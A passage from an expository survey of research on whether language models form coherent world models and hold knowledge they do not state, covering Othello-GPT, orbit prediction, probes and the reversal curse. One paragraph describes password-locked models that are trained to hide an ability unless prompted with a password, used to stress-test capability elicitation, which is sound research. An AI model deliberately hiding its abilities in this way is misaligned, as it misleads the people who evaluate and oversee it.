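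Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in two versions of Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves. The version trained on random legal games scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction. Even when they replaced half its moves with other legal ones, 99% of its games remained legal. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27, and replacing a tenth of its moves left only 5% of its games legal. The random games outnumbered the championship games by about 140 to one, so the effects of the kind of data and the amount of data are hard to separate. The compression score may also be a somewhat unfair measure of the championship network. Strong players rarely make certain legal moves, and the order of their moves gives clues about their style, so treating two routes to the same board differently can help predict their play. This is a weaker explanation for the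 illegal games that followed when moves were replaced.

They also tested general language models from 2023 and 2024 on puzzles about the seating order of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fully determined the order. For the compression test, the researchers gave each model two sets of clues that allowed the same seating orders, then asked whether further statements were consistent with each set. GPT-4 scored 0.21, and the best model scored 0.53.

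These scores are weaker evidence of incoherence than the taxi results, because ordinary mistakes could produce them. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly with probability 0.84 and its errors are independent. It would judge a statement the same way under both sets of clues with probability 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. Each test used five statements, and one mismatch meant failure, so the model would pass with probability 0.73⁵ = 0.21. GPT-4's score is about what a coherent model that makes independent errors at this rate would get.

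### Learning a new task from a few examples

A network could learn the rules of its own task in a form that doesn't help with any other task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by fine-tuning networks, which means training them a little further on new examples. A small set of examples doesn't determine the answer in every other case, and a network's inductive bias is its tendency to fill those gaps one way rather than another. If a network represents Othello in terms of board positions, it should use those positions to fill the gaps.

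Their method, the inductive bias probe, starts from a proposed set of states. For Othello, the researchers give each board a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune the network on 100 move lists with these labels, then record its predictions for other move lists. They repeat this with 100 different sets of examples and measure two probabilities:

respect = P(same prediction | same board)

distinguish = P(different predictions | different boards)

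Both measures are rescaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. The labels are arbitrary, so there is no single correct answer for a board that the network hasn't seen labelled. But if two lists of moves lead to the same board, the network should give them the same label. All the test lists contain the moves of a single opening in different orders, so a network can't do well just by noticing which squares the players have used.

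A transformer trained on 20 million Othello games scored 0.70 for respecting boards and 0.62 for distinguishing them. The same transformer with random initial parameters, fine-tuned on the same small datasets, scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning the game had not made the network more likely to base its predictions on the board. In the four other kinds of network that Vafa and colleagues tried, pretraining raised the first score and lowered the second.

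The pretrained networks tended to confuse boards that have the same legal moves. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. Networks fine-tuned to output the whole board often produced one that contained errors but had the right set of legal moves. The set of legal moves is less information than a state should contain, because two boards with the same legal moves now can have different ones later.

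The Othello scores call for caution for two reasons. A network that has never seen a game can score well, so a high score doesn't require knowledge of the game. The distinguishing score may also penalise a good representation. If a network stores the board square by square, two boards that differ by one disc have similar activations. After a hundred examples, it would be natural for the network to give them the same label, which the test counts as a failure.

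Pretraining did help on more natural tasks. When Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer to report whether black or white had more discs, its accuracy was 95.6% with pretraining and 75.4% without. The interventions described earlier also showed that Othello-GPT uses its board representation to choose legal moves. The network can adapt its information about the board to some new tasks, but it doesn't build on that information by default when it learns a new one.

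### Planets without gravity

The best-known result of the 2025 study concerns orbits. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to problems Kepler's work can't solve. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict planets' positions would learn Newton's law.

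They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were extremely accurate. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that the planet would stay put. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

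Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Given 1% of the true forces as training examples, the network predicted both the size and direction of the forces poorly for the orbits of our solar system.

They repeated the exercise with the sizes of forces in 10,000 simulated systems, then applied symbolic regression to the network's predictions. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It returned a different formula for each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they replaced the network with a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

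Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, which is more than the formulas justify. Symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers, including noisy ones. The five formulas show that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but they don't show that it has learned five different laws.

The design largely deals with another possible objection, that the task was impossible. The simulated planets don't pull on one another and hardly move the sun, so a heavy planet and a light one on the same orbit produce the same data, and a network can't learn their masses from that data. In the test on our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces so that a planet's mass cancelled out. In the larger test, they gave the network two true forces from each new system, enough to determine the unknown factor. They trained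 another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and its predicted forces didn't follow Newton's law either.

They ran a small version of the test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model got 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict it for the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. This is weak evidence about whether the models can apply Newton's law, because the test covered only five solar systems and the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so a model had to recognise the problem as well as solve it.

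### The case for rules of thumb

Researchers who tried to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT in 2024 found evidence that it works out the board with many independent decision rules, each concerned with a small part of it. This could explain how a network can predict so well and yet be so fragile. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it had only the rules. Vafa and colleagues cite this work alongside a 2024 study by Nikankin and colleagues, which also describes how language models do arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics".

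A collection of rules of thumb could add numbers. To work out 226 + 68, one rule might make every number ending in 4 more likely, because 6 + 8 ends in 4, while another makes every number in the 290s more likely, based on the rough size of the two inputs. Together they pick out 294. Neither rule is a procedure for addition, and the combination will fail wherever the rules are missing or too coarse.

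This account fits several of the results. Training reinforces anything that improves predictions on the training data, including rules that are wrong elsewhere. Two routes to the same intersection may trigger different rules, which would explain why a network allows different turns depending on the route taken. A detour produces a history for which the network has few rules. The account also explains why a probe can succeed on a network that fails the compression test, since different rules may give the same location for the taxi but different predictions about what can happen next.

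But a collection of local rules can also be a coherent model. A transformer with eight layers can't loop over the board as an ordinary program would, so it has to handle all the squares and directions in a few parallel steps. Even a perfect implementation of Othello might therefore look like a long list of local rules to a researcher who takes it apart. Its behaviour depends on whether the rules cover every case and agree with one another. The network trained on random games comes close to that standard on the compression and distinction tests. The inductive bias probe raises the more serious doubt, which is whether a network can use what such rules compute together when it learns a new task.

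### How much training and design explain

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply to the orbit result in *From Kepler to Newton*. They agree that the network did not learn Newton's law, but attribute the failure to its design choices.

One of these was how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own token. The tokens start out with unrelated random vectors, so the network has to learn that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe on the trained network's token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Nearby positions were badly jumbled. A force that depends on distance is hard to compute without accurate positions, although the network might store them in a nonlinear form.

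In a simpler problem with one coordinate, they measured how the error in this map depends on the number of training tokens D and the number of intervals V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of intervals therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving a new network the coordinates as plain numbers. They also added noise to its inputs during training, which taught it to recover from small errors in its own predictions.

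The new network still did not become Newtonian until they limited how far back it could look. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's last two positions are enough to determine the next, approximately by

r_{t+1} ≈ 2r_t − r_{t−1} − (Δt)² GM r_t / |r_t|³

Here r_t is the planet's position at step t, measured from the sun, Δt is the time between steps, and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. A network given only two positions has to compute something equivalent to that pull, while one given a hundred can instead fit an ellipse to them and extend it.

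The probe results matched this reasoning. When the network was given two positions, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the parameters of the ellipse with about 0.9. With a hundred positions, the scores were 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The network given a hundred positions also predicted orbits better, so Kepler's method was the better solution to its task.

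If Liu and colleagues are right, a researcher who fails to find the expected world model can't conclude that the network has only a collection of rules, because it may have a different and equally coherent model. However, their evidence is less decisive than the reversal makes it look. They used probes without intervening on the network, and because force is a smooth function of position, a probe can sometimes read it even from a wide untrained network. They also simplified the simulation and did not repeat the inductive bias test. Their work doesn't show that the original network had a coherent model either, and that network's jumbled map of positions gives little reason to think so.

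The training objective may also be at fault. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* that next-token prediction mainly makes a model's activations similar for histories that have the same next token. Training the model to predict tokens further ahead as well makes activations similar for histories that share a later future. Zhong and colleagues tested this on routes through street networks with 100 intersections. For histories with the same destination and next position, the average cosine similarity of the activations was 0.22 with ordinary training and 0.32 when the model learned to predict four tokens ahead.

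In a minimal linear model, training on two steps at once also strengthened direct links that no training route contains. For example, when the routes run from A through C to E and from B through D to E, it strengthened a link from A to D because C and D both lead to E. Zhong and colleagues therefore added a penalty for differences between the network's predictions of its own later activations and the actual activations. This raised the similarity to 0.38, which is still far from 1. They report that it also made networks trained on the Manhattan taxi routes more robust to disturbances.

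These replies weaken the claim that networks trained to predict can't form coherent models, since changes to the data, the inputs or the objective all help. But any particular network may still lack a coherent model. Nobody chooses a large language model's training text to cover a domain as evenly as random walks cover Manhattan, and for most domains there is no automaton to check the result against.

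### Large models and partial models

A defender of large language models can also argue that a network trained only on taxi directions is a poor stand-in for one trained on atlases, traffic reports and accounts of getting lost. Training on varied text should favor representations that serve many purposes, just as training on random walks favors a fuller map. The experiment on Claude described earlier provides some evidence for this, since the same swap of one country for another changed the answers to several kinds of question, though it often failed. The direct tests of large models by Vafa and colleagues are too small, and open to too many other explanations, to settle the matter.

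Another defence is that no useful model is complete. Zhu points out that a world model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. People also rely on partial models. For example, someone who drives to work every day may be unable to sketch the streets on either side of the route, but they still know how to get there.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands that a network represent everything, but it doesn't address the taxi result. A map of the underground leaves out most of a city, but the connections it shows are consistent with one another, whereas the reconstructed map of Manhattan contained streets that could not exist. A commuter can usually find a way around a closed road, but one unexpected turn was often enough to make the networks trained on shortest paths fail. Those networks did what they were trained to do, so how much the incoherence matters depends on whether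 anyone needs them to do more.

### What a competent agent must contain

The experiments so far look for a world model in a given network. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain one. The proof is a response to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that an intelligent agent needs no internal model because the world is its own best model.

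Their theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the current state completely and can reach any state from any other. The probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. A world model here is an estimate of those probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The agent always responds in the same way to the same history and goal. It need not be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem says that someone who can only watch what the agent does can then estimate every probability with an error of at most

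√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability.

The proof shows how to estimate a probability from an agent's choices. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 30% of the time. A researcher asks the robot to push the door 50 times and to commit either to the door opening at most k times or to it opening more than k times. The robot's first action shows which it has chosen. If k is 5, a competent robot picks "more than 5", and if k is 30, it picks "at most 30". The researcher raises k from zero and notes where the choice flips. For an ideal robot, this happens at about 15, and dividing 15 by 50 gives the probability of 0.3. The robot never states this probability, but its behaviour must depend on it for the robot to choose well.

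Each push counts as two subgoals and the initial choice as one, so this goal has a depth of 101. If δ is 0.1, the formula gives an error of at most 0.07. The bound shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals. It is less useful in practice for rare events, because a small absolute error may still be large compared with a tiny probability. Richens and colleagues note that an agent need not learn rare transitions.

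The result depends on the goals having multiple steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals concerning only the next state without its behavior revealing anything about the probabilities. Such an agent can make an outcome as likely as possible by identifying the best action, without estimating how often that action works.

They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals, at about the same rate as the theorem's bound. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and to environments they can see only in part.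 For partly random agents in a fully visible environment, δ must be below one half, and the estimate is less precise. The paper also proves a version that requires competence at far fewer goals.

The theorem doesn't show that language models have world models. A base model has no goals in this sense, and nobody has shown that a post-trained model meets the success condition for every goal in any realistic environment. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem establishes only that a world model is encoded in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. A gigantic table listing the right action for every history and goal would meet the success condition, as would a large enough collection of rules of thumb.

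The theorem is nevertheless compatible with the taxi experiments. On a street map, each turn leads to only one place, so P is always 0 or 1 and the formula gives an error of zero. If a driver could see the current intersection and had some fixed minimum chance of achieving every achievable goal, their choices would therefore encode a perfect map, whether they navigated by a map or by rules. A network with an incoherent map must fail at some journeys, and the detours exposed many of these failures.

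## Can a model know something it does not say?

A speaker who says "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" usually knows the verb should be "are" and would notice the mistake in a recording. Linguists use terms Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1960s to distinguish competence, which is what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, which is what the speaker does with it on a particular occasion.

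The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that language models have no gap between competence and performance, and that when they fail "it is their competence that is at fault". In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) take his reason to be that a network's parameters and input fully determine its probabilities for the next word. A person given more time can correct a slip, but a network would compute the same probabilities again. Hu and Levy reply that a model also assigns a probability to every sentence, and that these probabilities can conflict with its answers to questions about the sentence. They suggest treating the sentence probabilities as the model's competence and the answers as its performance.

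The distinction can become an excuse if every wrong answer counts as a lapse in performance, a problem that Gwern's remark about sampling also raised. A claim of hidden knowledge is testable only if it specifies a measurement other than the model's answers and a limit on the effort spent eliciting those answers. On this view, a model has hidden knowledge of a fact if the measurement identifies the right answer more reliably than the model's outputs do within that limit, and if the fact could not have entered the measurement from a source other than the model.

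### Asking a question or reading the probabilities

Hu and Levy compared two ways of testing the same ability. To test whether a model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, for example, a researcher can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The researcher can also put the phrase in a question that asks which word is most likely to come next. A model that handled the question perfectly would give each verb the same probability under both methods.

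Hu and Levy tested three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models and three sizes of Google's Flan-T5. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose between two endings such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", and tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and Levy read the probabilities from the output layer even when they asked the model a question, so unlucky sampling can't explain any difference between the methods.

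Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best score. The exceptions included two GPT-3.5 models that did relatively well with one form of question about sentence endings. The further a task and its wording were from plain next-word prediction, the more weakly the two measurements correlated. All the models that beat chance judged grammar more accurately when the prompt showed both sentences than when it showed one.

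Dentella and colleagues had already asked GPT-3 to judge sentences and concluded from its answers alone that it showed "a critical lack of understanding" of even common words. Hu and Levy argue that failing such questions doesn't prove a lack of understanding, though they don't claim that GPT-3 understood those words. Their own prompts contained no worked examples, and adding some might have narrowed the gap between the models' answers and the probabilities they assigned to sentences.

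In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether the format of a test hurts some models more than others. They took the idea from research on children. Infants of six to nine months look towards objects an adult names, well before they can say the names, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Psychologists call such extra requirements task demands.

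Hu and Frank gave 13 base models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, an easier and a harder version of four kinds of test. For grammar and word prediction, they compared reading probabilities with asking a question, as Hu and Levy had done. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared choosing from a list of answers with writing the answer. They measured the gap between the versions of three of the tests as

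gap = log( p₁ / (1 − p₁) ) − log( p₂ / (1 − p₂) )

where p₁ is the accuracy on the easier version and p₂ is the accuracy on the harder one. For example, a small model that gets 60% right on the easier version and 20% on the harder one has a gap of 1.79. A large model that gets 90% and 80% has a gap of 0.81.

The gap tended to shrink as models grew. The shrinkage was statistically significant for number puzzles, grammar and word prediction, though only narrowly for grammar. In several tests, however, the gap stayed about the same across sizes of the Pythia models. Hu and Frank also tested a single 7-billion-parameter model at ten points during training, and it showed abilities earlier on the easier versions than on the harder ones. A small model that fails a question may therefore have more of the tested ability than its score suggests, and comparisons between small and large models depend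 partly on the format of the test.

The easier format can also overstate a model's ability. In one reasoning problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat's price is $3, but the right answer is $1.50. Hu and Frank counted a model as correct if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one. On problems like this, small models slightly favoured the right answer over the tempting one but gave much more probability to other answers, so they had probably not solved the problems. This was also the only kind of test in which the link between model size and the gap was not significant.

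### Right answers that never come up

Reading probabilities still uses a model's output. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether activations contain facts that the output misses. Their definition starts with a question q, a set of right answers and a set of plausible wrong ones. Any method that gives each answer a score S then has a knowledge score:

K = (number of pairs with S(q, right) > S(q, wrong)) / (number of pairs)

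Each pair has one right answer and one wrong one. K is 1 if every right answer ranks above every wrong one. The full definition averages K over all the ways of wording the question. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some method that uses its activations has a higher average K than every method that uses only its output probabilities, by a statistically significant margin.

One of their questions asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. A thousand samples from Gemma-2-9B included "Volvo", which counts as correct, and four wrong answers, but never "Volvo Buses". Adding "Volvo Buses" gave two right answers and four wrong ones, which make eight right-wrong pairs. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Ranking the answers by probability put three pairs in the right order, so K was 0.375.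 When the researchers asked the model whether each answer was correct and ranked the answers by the probability of a yes, K rose to 0.625. A linear probe on the activations ranked all eight pairs correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues ran this test on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. The probe had a higher average K than the best output method in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative difference averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma. The best output method was always to ask the model whether an answer was correct. So some knowledge missing from a model's own answers is easy to find by asking it about a candidate answer, without looking at its activations.

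For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, even though the model had never produced it. In 7.2% of all questions, the model also gave the right answer a probability below 0.01. The table shows how often each way of choosing an answer was right.

| Way of choosing the answer | Llama-3-8B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) | Gemma-2-9B (%) | Average (%) |
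|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent of 1,000 samples | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Probe's top choice from the samples | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe's top choice, with the right answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice from the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe improved accuracy by only 2.5 points when it had to choose from the model's own samples. Adding the right answer to those samples raised accuracy by another 8.3 points on average. Gemma had the largest difference in K but gained the least from the added answer, so the two measures of hidden knowledge are not closely related.

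Whether a model has "never produced" an answer depends on how many samples are taken. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37. It would almost certainly appear in 10,000. Other answers may be so improbable that no practical amount of sampling would find them. Training a model to give those answers would count as capability creation under the definition used here, even if the facts were already in its parameters.

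The probe itself might have supplied the knowledge, so Gekhman and colleagues took precautions. They trained it on 2,000 other questions and removed any that also appeared in the test. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that nobody asked about in training was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. The probe therefore couldn't have memorised the facts it was tested on. They trained it mostly on questions the model could answer, pairing a correct answer from the model with a wrong one the model had also produced, so that the probe would learn to compare answers rather than detect difficult questions.

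The probe probably did more than measure how likely the model was to give each answer. The right answers in the probe's training data were the ones the model gave by default, so a probe that measured only likelihood would have ranked an answer the model never gives near the bottom. Luck also probably doesn't explain the results for most of the questions about marriages. The study's totals imply that these questions had, on average, more than 200 different wrong answers each, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first. Luck is a more plausible explanation for questions with few candidate answers, such as the one about the bus.

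The probe may have learned a subtler shortcut, partly preferring answers that look like database entries. The right answers used to train it all matched the wording in the source database, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which produces odder text. The added right answers were also database entries, so this preference could have raised their ranking. Researchers could check this by adding a wrong name from the same database and seeing how often the probe ranks it first.

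The comparison was also somewhat uneven. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 labelled questions, but they did not train the output methods or try to find the best prompts. The definition requires the probe to beat every output method, and they tested only three. A better prompt might close some of the gap.

Even if the result holds, it concerns recognition rather than recall. The probe read activations computed after the network had received both the question and a candidate answer. People often recognise a name they couldn't have produced, and Gekhman and colleagues compare the result to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The experiment shows that the models' activations distinguish some right answers from wrong ones, but not that they contain the right answer before someone supplies it.

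### Facts that a question cannot reach

A model's parameters may also store a fact that no question brings into the activations. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied this in *Physics of Language Models* using biographies of 100,000 invented people, so they knew exactly what the training text contained. Each biography had six sentences. One gave Anya Briar Forger's date of birth (October 2, 1996), then her home town, university, field of study, employer (Meta Platforms) and place of work.

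They trained a small transformer on the biographies until it could predict the first token of each fact more than 99% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half the people, such as which company a person worked for, and tested it on the other half. It learned to answer the questions it was trained on, but got 9.7% right for the other people, whose biographies it had also memorised. More than half of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A network over five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed.

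Varying the biographies raised accuracy substantially, even though the facts stayed the same. Accuracy reached 41% with five differently worded biographies per person, 70% with the original sentences in five different orders, and 96.6% with five biographies that differed in both wording and order.

Probes showed why. When every person had a single biography in the fixed order, a probe for the employer did no better than guessing until the token just before the employer's name, where it became almost perfect. The network had learned to predict the employer from all the preceding text, including the birth date and university, rather than from the person's name alone. A question gives only the name, so the network lacks the other details it learned to use. With varied biographies, the network could not rely on the order, and probes could read all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the network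 had read the name.

It is hard to say whether the first network knows where Anya works. It will complete her biography with "Meta Platforms", so at least one method retrieves the fact. But it would not answer a question that contains only her name, however the question was worded, and fine-tuning on questions about 50,000 other people did not change this. The network could presumably still answer by first reciting the biography from the beginning, since each sentence would cue the next.

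The failure can be avoided even with one biography per person. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into the original training, the network answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly. Adding varied biographies for some people also improved its answers about people who had only one. Large models train on text that describes well-known people in many ways, so the failure is most likely for obscure facts that always appear in the same wording.

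Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model can also store a fact in only one direction. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order. When the name came first in training, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right description for 50.0% of test prompts containing the name, but gave the right name for none of those containing the description. When the description came first, it was right on 96.7% of prompts in the order it had learned and 0.1% in reverse.

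A model that answers incorrectly might still have some knowledge of the right answer, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no detectable difference in any of 12 training runs. By this measure, the model's output contained no trace of the reversed fact. Models could easily reverse the sentence when it was in the prompt rather than the training data, so the failure didn't come from an inability to reason about it.

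A similar pattern appears with real people. GPT-4 could name the parent in 79% of the celebrity–parent pairs tested, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity in only 33% of the pairs it had got right, even with ten tries each. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences GPT-4 saw in training, and its post-training may have made it reluctant to discuss private individuals. But Meta's Llama-1 base models, which had no post-training, were also much better at naming parents than children.

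Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" changes how the network represents A so that it predicts B, but the training objective doesn't reward changing how it represents B so that it predicts A. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's results. Their biographies all began with the person's name, and their questions used the name too, so the varied biographies taught the network to recall facts from a name, as the questions required. The 30 wordings of each fact about Daphne Barrington all kept the same order, so they didn't teach the network to recall the fact in the opposite direction.

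Whether a model fails at reversal depends on how it was trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, got about 80% right on a reversal test on which Llama got 0%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tests for the same amount of computation. These methods supply the missing direction during training, so they are better described as adding a link than as revealing a hidden one.

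### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

In most studies, researchers can't be sure that the model has the ability they are looking for. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) avoids this problem by training models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability. A model can therefore score poorly and still have an ability that a little training brings back. However, an ability hidden by a password may be easier to recover than one that pretraining never connected to the question, as with Anya's employer.

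A model may also acquire an ability before ordinary prompts can bring it out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and Lee (2024) found points during training when they could get generative models to manipulate a concept by intervening on the models' internal computations, but not yet by using a simple prompt. They present the claim that this happens in generative models in general as a hypothesis. The models they studied learned from synthetic toy data rather than ordinary text, so the result is only suggestive for language models.

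### Whether there is one store of knowledge

The idea of hidden knowledge assumes that a model has knowledge that some prompts reach and others miss. The blogger nostalgebraist questioned that assumption about GPT-3 in *larger language models may disappoint you*, written in July 2021. When GPT-3 solves a problem with one prompt and fails with another, the prompts may be triggering different learned patterns, some of which happen to give the right answer, rather than drawing on a single store of skill. In that case, the success wouldn't show that GPT-3 had the skill all along, as an enthusiast would infer. Nostalgebraist published the essay as an unfinished draft that November and said he no longer fully endorsed all of it.

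Researchers have drawn a similar conclusion about facts. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) describes work in which models often answered paraphrases of the same question inconsistently, which suggested that they had not learned the facts in a general form. It also describes work in which trained probes extracted more facts than written prompts had. Both findings can be true, because a probe may find a fact that the model can use only with some wordings.

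The reversal curse supports the sceptics. If GPT-3 had stored a single fact linking Daphne Barrington to the film, asking about the film should have made her name at least slightly more probable. The biographies show that how a model stores facts can also depend on the training text. When the network was trained on varied biographies, all six facts were available from the name, which is close to what people mean by a store, but when it saw only one fixed biography of each person, it learned a chain of associations that worked only in the original order. A large model probably contains both kinds of memory, since people write about some subjects in many ways and about others only once.

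Changing a fact inside a model is a better test of whether several answers depend on one representation than asking again. If they do, the change should affect them all. The experiment that swapped France for China inside Claude partly met this test. Gekhman and colleagues' evidence doesn't settle whether hidden facts are stored this way. Their definition averages over every wording of a question, but they tested only one wording of each to save computation. The probe might therefore have ranked a fact perfectly with that wording but not with another.

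## How much do written reasoning and repeated attempts add to a fixed model?

Allen-Zhu and Li's network could not name Anya's employer when a question gave only her name, but it presumably could have if it had first written out her biography. Writing and repeated attempts can both change what a network is able to do without changing its parameters. Written steps let a model carry out a longer computation, and repeated attempts give it more chances to produce an answer that it rarely gives.

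### Why one pass is not enough

Each activation in a transformer depends only on activations in the layer below, at the same and earlier positions in the text. A network with 50 layers therefore does 50 rounds of computation before it outputs probabilities for the next token. A longer input adds computation to each round, but the number of rounds stays the same.

A model can get around this limit by writing. Each new token goes back in at the first layer, so a result that took all 50 layers to compute becomes the starting point for 50 more. A model that writes a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning before its answer) gets another pass through the network for every token.

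Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, illustrate the problem with a list of swaps. Say that five boxes hold the items A to E, and the instructions are to swap the contents of boxes 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. A model could write down the state after each swap:

| After | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 | Box 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
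| Swap 1 and 3 | C | B | A | D | E |
| Swap 3 and 5 | C | B | E | D | A |
| Swap 4 and 2 | C | D | E | B | A |

Each row follows from the row above and a single swap, so the model needs only a few layers to write it, however long the list is. It then only has to read the last row to say where E ended up.

Without the rows, the network has to work out the combined effect of all the swaps in one pass. It can do better than one swap per layer by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. But a thousand swaps take ten rounds of pairing and a million take twenty, so a long enough sequence needs more rounds than a fixed number of layers can perform.

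Some long lists, such as instructions to move a clock hand forward by various amounts, don't have this problem, because their order doesn't matter and the network can add up all the amounts at once. Nobody knows a shortcut like this for rearranging five or more objects. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studies such rearrangements because any other problem in the same family of state-tracking tasks can be converted into one. Merrill and colleagues prove that following a chess game is as hard as following the swaps, at least when the record gives only the squares each piece moves from and to. They argue that running code and tracking who holds what in a story have the same structure.

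### What the theory says

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can compute. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
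| About n | Anything a finite automaton can, including the list of swaps |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² | Exactly the problems a conventional computer can solve in a time that is a fixed power of n |

In the main step of their proof, Merrill and Sabharwal design a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one step for each step the machine takes. A street map is a finite automaton, so a network that wrote down its current intersection after every turn could in principle follow a route of any length. By contrast, Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of written steps would help. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that T written steps are enough for any problem a circuit with T gates can solve.

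One limit of these results is that no one has proved that fixed-depth circuits can't follow the swaps, although most experts believe they can't. The construction also uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified design. Most importantly, the theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. A number of steps that grows as a power of n can also be far too many to run on a large model.

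### Taking the written steps away

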